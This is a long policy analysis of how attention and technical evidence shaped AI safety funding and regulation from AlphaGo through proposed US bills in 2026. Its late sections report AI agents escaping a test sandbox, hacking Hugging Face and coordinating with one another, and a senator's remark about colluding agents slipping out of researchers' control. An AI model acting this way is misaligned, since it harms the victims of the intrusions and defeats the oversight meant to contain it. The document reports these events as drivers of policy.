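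Publications offer a partial check because they don't depend on donors or on lists of organisations. A search that counts each AI safety preprint once found 351 in 2021, 427 in 2022 and 890 in 2023. Output grew by about a fifth in the second year after GPT-3 and doubled in the year after ChatGPT. Some of the delay is natural, since a laboratory that opens in 2021 may need a year or two to publish much. But many of the new papers probably came from researchers who first took up safety when chatbots became a popular topic, and a count of new organisations would miss them. The growth is also somewhat inflated because "safety" became fashionable and researchers began to use the word for work they would once have described differently.

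### Whether the response to GPT-3 was modest

The change in public advocacy after GPT-3 can fairly be called modest. None of the groups that the list's compiler labelled as advocacy dates from 2020 or 2021, and the one group that did campaign from 2020 focused on a different issue. Three years later, several organisations existed mainly to campaign about advanced AI. The numbers are tiny, but the comparison doesn't rely on staff estimates or on how anyone classified a grant.

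Technical safety research did respond to GPT-3. The number of research groups multiplied within two and a half years of its release, and two of the best-known groups grew directly out of work on large language models. Readily available funding also helped, probably a lot in 2021 and early 2022. Even so, people who say the field did not respond to GPT-3 are looking only at its public activity.

Policy work is the hardest to judge because its funding and its organisations grew at different times. Few new policy bodies opened after GPT-3, but funders were expanding what they had already built. CSET received $46.9 million in 2021, and smaller governance grants were multiplying from a low base. After ChatGPT, more institutions appeared, including some funded by governments, while the largest private donor spent the first year mostly hiring. Private funding for policy had therefore begun to move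 before ChatGPT, whereas government money and resources for campaigning moved only afterwards.

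## What moved governments

Governments had already committed large sums to AI after an earlier famous demonstration, AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol in March 2016. South Korea and then China announced national AI programmes after the match, and people close to both governments said they did so partly because of it. Almost all the money was meant to build AI faster, so public excitement about AI does not necessarily make a government worry about its risks.

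This section distinguishes attention, framing and binding action. Attention is how often officials and legislators discuss AI. Framing is what they think the issue is about, such as economic growth, rivalry with another country or danger to the public. Binding action means adopting rules that companies or officials must obey. Frequent discussion of AI does not mean that a government sees it as dangerous, and even a government that does may not adopt binding rules.

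### South Korea after the Seoul match

South Korea's trade ministry met experts from companies and universities on 14 March 2016, the day before the last game of Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo. According to ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, the ministry planned to raise yearly research funding for robots, drones and self-driving cars from 13 billion to 20 billion won (about $17 million), set up an AI task force and "drastically ease regulations". Three days later President Park Geun-hye announced about 1 trillion won for AI research over five years, nearly seven times what Britain promised its AI taskforce in 2023. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* adds that the government would support a research centre that private companies were setting up near Seoul.

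Park herself credited the match, calling Korean society "ironically lucky" that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI in time, in a remark quoted in Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* likewise describes the science ministry's new AI strategy as a response to "soaring public attention". Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the NZ Herald that investing in AI became a popular government catchphrase after the match and that officials had paid it little attention before.

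But two days is too little time to design a five-year programme. ETNews reported that the science ministry had decided to speed up its work on an "intelligence information society", which means the work had already begun. The match probably made an existing plan larger and easier to announce.

Some scholars think that officials and businesses used the shock for their own ends. Maeng (2018), in *“Alphago Shock” and AI’s Effect on Korean Society*, argues that the phrase "AlphaGo shock" was vague enough for people with different aims to rally behind it, as was "the fourth industrial revolution", a slogan that the World Economic Forum had popularised weeks earlier. Kim (2021), in *Promoting the ICT Industry for the future with fears from the past*, finds that political and business leaders used the slogan to justify deregulation and support for the technology industry, and appealed to a fear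 that a country that fell behind could be colonised again. The match fitted easily into this story. In March 2016, a Korea JoongAng Daily editorial, *The AlphaGo shock*, complained that Korea lagged in software and called for a long-term plan to catch up.

South Korea's government responded more to what people saw AI systems do than to how advanced the systems were. After Koreans watched AlphaGo beat a champion, legislators introduced AI bills that mostly promoted the industry, and all of them lapsed in May 2020. Lee Luda, a much less impressive chatbot, did more to raise concern about harm. The start-up ScatterLab released it in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and it gained hundreds of thousands of users within a month. But it also offended users with discriminatory remarks and disclosed personal data. ScatterLab withdrew it, and the privacy regulator fined the company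 in April 2021. Legislators proposed stricter bills with special duties for "high-risk" AI, though none had passed by early 2024.

### Whether AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment"

China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan in July 2017. It aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, with a core AI industry producing 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) of output. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who had advised on the plan called AlphaGo's mastery of Go a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. They said AlphaGo had prompted officials to reconsider their AI strategy immediately.

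Many later accounts repeat the phrase, but much of the evidence for it comes from the same two people, whom the *New York Times* interviewed but did not name. Quartz more cautiously reported them as saying that the defeats had played a role.

The dates suggest a slower and more mixed process. In July 2016, four months after the Seoul match, the Chinese government announced 15 national science megaprojects for the period to 2030. If the match had changed strategy at once, AI should have been on that list, but it was not, although officials may have largely settled the list before March. The government added AI as the sixteenth project in February 2017. In the meantime, the Obama administration had published three reports on AI, which Ding and the defence analyst Elsa Kania name as a second trigger in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019). Searches for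 AI on Baidu, China's main search engine, spiked after the match and again after the reports, and Ding says some Chinese policymakers thought the United States was far ahead of them in planning.

AlphaGo's defeat of the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017 came too late to have started China's AI plan, although the investor Kai-Fu Lee points out that the plan appeared less than two months later. By the time of the match, AI was already a megaproject, and earlier plans for robotics and the internet economy contained parts of the strategy.

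Some of AlphaGo's influence may have come from what it showed about the technology. Kania observed that Go roughly resembles warfare in its strategy and tactics, so a program that mastered it might lead to one that could help commanders make decisions. A military planner could draw that conclusion regardless of how many people watched. According to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), the government blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's defeat. Officials who block coverage are probably not responding to public pressure, so attention among officials and their advisers seems to have mattered more than attention among voters or viewers would in a democracy.

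Specialists in Chinese policy have explained the plan without relying on Go. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) attributes it to a long tradition of central planning and to the interests of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. That analysis was published less than two weeks after the plan and does not mention AlphaGo. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the plan to the government's search for new sources of growth, and describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation. AlphaGo probably helped to put AI near the top of an industrial policy that China would have pursued anyway.

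The plan in turn alarmed the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication, and says that technology companies soon cited the race as a reason not to regulate them. If AlphaGo influenced American policy, it may have done so mainly through rivalry with China.

### How legislators came to discuss AI

Studies of legislators test more systematically whether public attention moves governments. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of the US Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. It used keywords to identify messages about innovation, ethics or international competition, and compared the weekly counts.

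Members of Congress together posted about 6.7 tweets on AI in an average week. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, Congress posted about 1.5 more, an increase of 22%. Public tweeting rose by only 2.4% when Congress tweeted more. In a second model that included the newspaper and allowed for delays of up to two weeks, public tweets accounted for 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

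The results differed by subject. A similar rise in public tweets about innovation was associated with 20% more tweets about innovation from Congress. The increases for ethics (13%) and competition (4%) were not statistically significant. The ethics result is inconclusive because Congress posted only about two tweets a week on the subject, so a modest influence would have been hard to detect. But the longer trend suggests that legislators' concern about ethics had other sources. Over the three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, but only from 5 or 6% to 8% of the public's.

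Schiff warns that these patterns don't prove causation, because an outside event could make both groups tweet more. People who use the hashtag #AI are also an unusual sample of the public. His data stop before GPT-3, so they show how Congress responded when AI was still a minor subject.

An experiment can get closer to causes. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* describes emails about AI policy that researchers and an AI think tank sent to more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and the control emails gave only the organisation's background. The emails also presented AI as either a matter of technological competition or an ethical one. The researchers recorded who clicked on links to further material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

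Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories by 34%. The researchers concluded that the two worked equally well. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Ethics interested the offices as much as competition did. Engagement was higher in states with less experience of AI policy and in more professional legislatures.

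The experiment suggests that officials engage with technical expertise, but no more than with a good story. This counts against any version of the evidence view in which officials respond mainly to technical facts. Clicking takes very little effort, though, and the study did not measure whether anyone drafted a bill or changed a vote.

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that discussion of AI surged after ChatGPT's release in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore's parliament and the Swiss Federal Assembly, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. The analysis combined language-analysis software with close reading and covered speeches from 2014 to 2024, a period that also included AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Switzerland and Singapore are far from the main centres of the AI safety field, so the field's preparation is unlikely to explain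 a surge that happened in all four legislatures at about the same time.

The legislatures, however, viewed the problem differently. American speakers emphasised defence, Singaporean speakers focused on innovation and jobs, and members of the European Parliament stressed ethical governance. Swiss legislators said less about AI and concentrated on regulation when they discussed it. Each legislature seems to have fitted AI into its existing concerns.

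A narrower study of the European Parliament found the same persistence. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined the narratives in its documents from 2020 to 2024, meaning whom the documents cast as heroes and beneficiaries and what action they proposed. The German internet research institute CAIS, which is separate from the Center for AI Safety, summarises their findings in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Throughout the period, the documents expressed confidence that governments could control AI and called for coordinated regulation, and ChatGPT had little effect on either. This is compatible with the surge that Suter and colleagues found, because members can repeat the same narratives more often. The Parliament had also been working on an AI law since 2021, so it had less need than other legislatures to form a position.

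Swedish politicians wrote only 14 of the 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI that *Setting the AI Agenda* examined, while academics wrote 31. The study began with 318 pieces from 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI and kept those that were really about it. The number of pieces rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially those about near-term risks. Eleven made an argument about long-term or existential risk, and none of those came from a politician, though the study's breakdown by type of risk covers only 12 of the politicians' 14 articles.

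But opinion pages are a poor guide to what a government is doing. Sweden chaired the meetings of EU ministers in the first half of 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI law, so Swedish politicians may have been working on AI without writing about it.

### The measures of 2022 and 2023

Government measures from this period differed widely in what they required, and some of the strictest had little to do with the risks that worried safety groups.

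| Measure | Date | Main concern | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on chips | October 2022 | Rivalry with China | Binding on exporters |
| Italian order against ChatGPT | March 2023 | Privacy | Binding on OpenAI |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | July 2023 | Control of information and economic growth | Binding on public services |
| Promises by US companies to the White House | July 2023 | Safety, security and trust | Voluntary |
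| US executive order | October 2023 | Many, including dangerous capabilities | Binding on agencies, with reporting duties for some companies |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Serious harm from the most capable models | None |
| British and American safety institutes | November 2023 | Testing the most capable models | No power to block a release |
| Political agreement on the EU AI Act | December 2023 | Safety and fundamental rights | Binding once in force |

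The chip controls are the clearest case of forceful government action without a surge of public interest. On 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Singer and Sheehan write that the controls looked at the time like a major, perhaps existential, threat to Chinese AI. Their effect was modest because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American chipmaker Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

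The controls relied on a technical judgement, shared by safety researchers, that progress in AI depends heavily on computing power. In that sense, technical evidence affected policy before the public took an interest. But the administration wanted to slow a rival rather than make AI safer, and the controls did not restrict what American companies could train.

### Britain's change of course

In Britain, the framing of AI changed quickly. On 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch and two weeks after GPT-4's, the government published a policy paper that proposed no new AI law and no new regulator. Existing regulators would apply five general principles to their own industries, and the government's main concern was to encourage innovation. The paper gave no sign that the two models had convinced ministers that AI was an urgent danger, though civil servants had presumably drafted most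 of it before GPT-4 came out.

In April the government announced the £100 million for its AI taskforce and said the money would build Britain's own AI capability and help make the technology safe. In late May Sunak met the heads of the leading laboratories, and the extinction statement appeared six days later. In early June he announced an international summit on AI safety. By September the government had renamed the taskforce after "frontier AI", the most capable models, and its work concentrated on their risks.

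Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes Britain's shift to a sense of crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The timing supports this account, since Britain's approach changed most after the public warnings of the spring. But Cheung's approach emphasises ideas, and Sunak also had a more ordinary political motive, since leading on AI safety gave Britain an international role after it left the European Union. He openly promoted the country as a home for AI safety regulation.

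The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration committed them to cooperate but set no rules for companies. Leading developers also voluntarily agreed to let governments test new models before release. The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, a government body whose researchers could run such tests.

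Legislation did not follow the change in language. Sunak said shortly before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate, and five days after the summit the government published a legislative programme for the next year that contained no general AI bill. Britain had changed how it described AI and how it spent public money, but companies could still release any model they chose.

### The Senate forums and the executive order

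In the US Senate, Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI for senators between September and December 2023. The guests included company executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. One forum was about long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". Few legislatures had spent so much time on the risks that most concerned safety groups, but Congress passed no broad AI law that year.

The White House went further. Its non-binding "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", published in October 2022, covered discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions, but not extinction or loss of control. In July 2023 the administration persuaded seven companies to promise outside testing and other safeguards, and on 30 October President Biden signed an executive order. The order still addressed discrimination and privacy, but added concerns about AI that could evade human control or help people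 make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Most of the order instructed government agencies to write guidance or reports. Its strictest requirement for companies, which relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, was that anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government and share safety test results. No developer was known to have trained a model that large, so the rule affected plans more than existing products. The order did not require a licence or allow officials to stop a release, and a later president could revoke it. Two days after the order, the administration announced an American AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the standards agency. The institute could write guidelines and test models but could not enforce anything.

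The order fits the view that public attention and technical evidence affect policy in different ways. Public attention helps explain why a president put political effort into AI in 2023, when GPT-3 had prompted nothing comparable. The computing threshold was based on technical evidence that larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. The agencies also needed people who could turn that evidence into a rule, so donor-funded fellows and outside experts may have mattered too. The order alone cannot show how much each of these factors contributed.

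### Governments that used laws they already had

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, in the same week that Britain's policy paper proposed no new AI law. On binding action, this contradicted the preparation view, which predicted that governments close to safety groups would act first. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way to object to the use of personal data. The authority acted under an existing privacy law, so it did not need a theory about dangerous AI. As with Lee Luda in Korea, a popular product had given a regulator something specific to investigate.

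China also had rules and officials ready, though not because of AI safety charities. Its internet regulator had issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on synthetic media soon afterwards. According to Singer and Sheehan, these rules created a register of algorithms that the regulator later adapted for generative AI, and gave officials practice in dealing with AI companies. The regulator's draft rules for generative AI, published in April 2023, would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data and outputs, which was practically impossible.

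The final version, in July, was softer, after Chinese scholars had published objections and companies including Baidu had lobbied quietly. China's leaders had also seen from ChatGPT that their companies were behind American ones, at a time when the economy was weak and youth unemployment had reached 21.3%. Singer and Sheehan argue that this combination made the government willing to accept less control in order to catch up. ChatGPT's release, which had led to talk of catastrophe in Britain, therefore pushed China towards looser regulation than its officials had first proposed.

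The European Union had the largest piece of legislation in progress. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted systems by intended use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring and policing. A model like GPT-3 has no single intended use, so it fitted the scheme badly. In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the meetings of EU ministers, proposed a separate provision that would have left most general-purpose AI systems outside the act. France, the next chair, proposed duties for them in May 2022. On 18 November, twelve days before ChatGPT's release, ambassadors from the member states agreed a common text that applied some of the act's duties to general-purpose systems and left the details for later.

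The early drafting shows that European officials had noticed the problem before ChatGPT was released. The Future of Life Institute had been urging them since 2021 to cover general-purpose systems. But the text of November 2022 was only the governments' negotiating position, and the provisions grew considerably afterwards. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the large models behind products like ChatGPT. The political agreement that December set rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. So the content of the law changed considerably while the Parliament's narratives about AI stayed much the same.

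Attention did not push every government towards tougher rules. In November 2023 France, whose own AI start-ups had become prominent, joined Germany and Italy in asking that the EU AI Act let companies regulate their own large models through codes of conduct instead of imposing binding duties. The final agreement kept the binding duties.

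## What happened after 2023, when attention and capability moved apart

In 2024 AI models kept improving while many governments became less interested in regulating them. The four explanations came from the contrast between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so the years after 2023 are a fairer test of them.

### The veto in California

Berger gave two American examples of the weaker appetite for AI safety policy in 2024. The Senate's 2023 forums had led to no meaningful legislation, and California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a safety bill the state legislature passed in August.

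The bill, SB 1047, would have covered developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), these developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

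In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it set strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was risky. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

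Taken at face value, Newsom's veto message supports the evidence view, since he was asking for better technical evidence. But he also noted in it that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, thanked Newsom and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". His main objection implied extending the bill to smaller models, which would have burdened more companies, so it is doubtful that the technical argument alone decided the matter.

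Groups that were already prepared did much of the work on SB 1047. Its sponsors included Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had published the extinction statement. They got this detailed bill through the legislature within 16 months of that statement, then lost to opponents with more money and better access to the governor.

Berger had not predicted how strongly opponents would organise. He thought some opposition was easy to explain, because AI had become so valuable and had not yet caused large public harms. But he also wondered whether safety advocates had overreached. The original SB 1047 had mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents, and he considered the hostility of open-source developers especially damaging. If he is right, the publicity of 2023 encouraged safety groups to make demands that helped create an opposing lobby.

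The opposition grew in 2025. France renamed the next international summit the AI Action Summit and gave safety a minor place in it. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order three weeks earlier, on his first day in office. An election had changed who made American policy, though public attention had not fallen and the technology had not suffered a setback.

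### Whether the public lost interest

Public interest in a problem often fades by itself. *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay about the environment by the economist Anthony Downs, introduced the term *issue-attention cycle* for this pattern. At first only specialists worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is briefly confident that society can solve it. Over time, people learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place. After that, attention stays low with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive.

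The politics of 2023 and 2024 resemble the middle of this cycle. Leaders held summits and founded institutes in the first year, then discovered in the second that binding rules would cost powerful companies money. The British and American safety institutes survived changes of government, although both governments dropped the word "safety" from the institutes' names.

Measures of public attention fit the cycle much less well. In Pew's polls, awareness of AI kept rising after 2023 while concern held steady. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024. Google searches for ChatGPT dipped in the summer of 2023, when many students were on holiday, but were well above their spring 2023 level by late 2024.

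Searches and user counts are poor measures of worry, since many people who type "ChatGPT" into Google just want to open it. When Gallup asked Americans in 2024 to name the country's most important problem, hardly any named AI. Interest in AI as a product grew, while concern about it was widespread but shallow and did not collapse. Rising opposition explains the decline in appetite for policy better than falling attention does.

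This result counts against the simplest form of the attention view, because attention held up while policy stalled. It does not show what safety groups would do if the public lost interest, since that never happened. More non-technical safety groups opened in 2024 than in 2023, and MIRI was building its communications team. The groups were either responding to continued public interest or carrying out plans they had made in 2023.

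### Funders who moved on technical grounds

If organised opposition made policy work less productive, a funder that prioritises tractable work should have shifted towards research. Open Philanthropy did shift, committing about $50 million to technical safety research projects in 2024, but Berger later judged that it had moved too slowly. This was partly because a search for an experienced outsider to run the programme had failed. He also admitted that the organisation had been disappointed by its earlier technical grants and "didn't update fast enough" on how better models were changing the potential returns.

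Berger published this admission in March 2025, along with an open request for proposals that aimed to give out at least $40 million within a few months. The admission shows that technical evidence does not automatically change funding. Open Philanthropy had specialists who followed AI closely, yet it took years to revise the poor opinion of technical research it had formed when models were weaker. No burst of publicity had prompted the change.

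80,000 Hours, the careers charity, made a similar move in 2025. It had long ranked AI among the most pressing problems but also covered many others. It now announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because it thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. The charity did not cite growing public interest as a reason, which fits the evidence view. However, it hardly counts as a second independent case, because it relies heavily on Open Philanthropy's money, belongs to the same community, and popularised the same three criteria for choosing causes.

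By October 2025 the funder Coefficient Giving was more hopeful about politics. Its article *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reported that AI progress had increased "political appetite" for advocacy and communications and led to many promising initiatives. The article was meant to attract donors, so the funder had reason to emphasise opportunities. Still, it describes how better models can themselves make officials pay attention, a link that is easy to miss when attention and capability are treated as rival causes.

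### Reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5

Three releases between September 2024 and August 2025 make the effects of public attention and technical evidence easier to separate, because their publicity was out of proportion to their technical novelty.

OpenAI released the first version of o1, a *reasoning model*, on 12 September 2024. The company had trained it by trial and error with rewards to work through a problem at length before answering. The full version of o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, compared with about 12% for OpenAI's previous model. In December the company announced o3, which scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles. The model before o1 had scored about 5% on them.

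When o1 appeared, specialists saw a new way to improve AI that did not depend only on larger training runs. Most other people noticed little, since they already had a chatbot that could answer ordinary questions and few needed help with olympiad problems. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 seventeen days after o1's release. Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours made their changes over the next several months, which fits the idea that technical advances influence specialists before governments. But Berger cited the general growth in language models' abilities, not reasoning models in particular.

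By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 drew an enormous public reaction without showing that AI could do anything new. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. DeepSeek reported a score of 79.8% on the same mathematics examination, against 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December. People who knew o1 did learn that a Chinese company could match it within months and was willing to publish its methods. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

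The attention R1 drew did not help the safety groups, which suggests that attention by itself does not produce safety policy. Officials responded to R1 based on concerns they already had, as South Korean officials had with AlphaGo. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, and two weeks later the Paris summit sidelined safety. Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek within ten days of R1's release, again citing privacy, and several governments banned the app from official devices because of its links to China.

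OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Many users were disappointed, but its measured performance was roughly on trend. METR, a group that tests AI on tasks of different lengths, estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours, compared with about an hour and a half for o3. Coefficient Giving noted that GPT-5 also reached OpenAI's "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical misuse. Yet David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, took the state of the field that week as a sign that predictions of runaway progress had been wrong.

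Impressions of a launch can therefore sway an official more than test results do, and in either direction. But the disappointment did not stop legislation in California. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it leaves out SB 1047's liability rules and shutdown requirement. After the veto he had asked a group of academics to recommend an approach, and the new bill drew on their report. A narrower proposal, prepared over a year by people the governor had chosen, explains the timing better than a burst of attention or a sudden technical advance does.

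### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI systems caused the kind of public trouble that Berger had noted was missing in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a hack lasting several days in which OpenAI's agents coordinated with one another. Separately, the US Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models whose hacking abilities alarmed it, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The administration that had revoked Biden's order was now blocking models, and like Italy's regulator, it used a law written for another purpose.

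Incidents supply some capability evidence and some publicity, but they differ from both. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model could break into a company's systems. An actual break-in also shows that the developer's safeguards failed, which is new information even to people who believed the score. It gives officials a victim to talk about and specific failures to legislate against.

Supporters of the attention view and of the evidence view can both cite such an event afterwards, so it does little to decide between the two views. It tests Berger's account of the opposition more directly. If the lack of visible harm helped opponents of regulation in 2024, an incident should have weakened them. Consistent with this, OpenAI was within months supporting bills it had previously declined to endorse.

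### What came before the federal bills

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their common structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

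Work on the FRONTIER Act began before the summer's incidents could have had much effect. On 4 June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. When the sponsors introduced the act on 23 July, Obernolte justified it by saying that AI was "advancing rapidly", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

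Later that month, staff at AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI that builds better AI. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including chief executives and chief scientists. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presented a bill to monitor self-improving AI as a direct response to the letter.

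The letter also changed what one safety group worked on. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts how advanced AI might develop, had published a plan in which international agreement came before serious domestic rules. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to pace the US frontier* that they spent most of the week after the letter drafting domestic proposals instead. They already thought AI could be catastrophic. The letter showed that many insiders were willing to say so together, which is how Yudkowsky thought an alarm would work, but it was not a new technical result.

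Activity in Congress peaked in mid-September. On the 10th, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. Three days later, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had been hearing about an existential threat "for years". He said three things were new: researchers losing control of colluding AI agents, faster progress than anyone had assumed, and that week's warnings from experts and executives.

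On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders that cited the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents", whistleblowers' accounts and rising public concern. The signatories included Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had both worked on SB 1047, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Established safety groups now had the broader support they had lacked in 2023. The signatories asked for binding standards set by government, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

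Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the AI bills that had come out of committee over the summer had reached the House floor. After the November elections, Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

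The elections probably affected the content of the bills more than the decision to write them. The June draft would have overridden stronger state laws, but none of the three proposals would, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift". In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also have overridden such laws. But the sponsors had changed. Obernolte was no longer formally on the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act had a Democratic author, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer. Some of the shift therefore reflects who was writing the bills rather than anyone changing their mind.

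The SAFE AI Act's sponsors gave their reasons in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs said that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Don Beyer, a co-sponsor, pointed to recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Neither named a benchmark or a new model. Politicians may naturally choose the most vivid example, but the incidents also determined part of the outline, since it requires companies to report such incidents.

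The public was concerned about AI throughout this period, though it is hard to say how much effect this had. Rep. Lieu's office cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a way to shut AI systems down. Majorities had also worried about AI in 2023 and 2024, when Congress passed nothing comparable. Concern probably made the bills safer to sponsor without determining when they appeared.

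### The companies' change of position

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. On 9 September 2026, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and had reconsidered because of the "recent jump in capabilities". This is the most direct statement by a major company that technical evidence changed its policy. The title also includes Kingdon's term "policy window".

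A company has an interest in how it explains its own lobbying, and parts of this explanation are weak. One of the four bills protects children who use companion chatbots, which has little to do with a jump in the most advanced capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI gave up little by supporting them. Lehane also proposed that a company should notify anyone whose security its models had broken through during testing. That closely matches what had happened to Hugging Face, which the statement does not mention. A company in that position would rather talk about how impressive its models had become than admit it had lost control of one.

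However, Lehane wanted the strictest rules to apply to a handful of large laboratories and to spare start-ups. This is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI was trying to use regulation to shut out small competitors.

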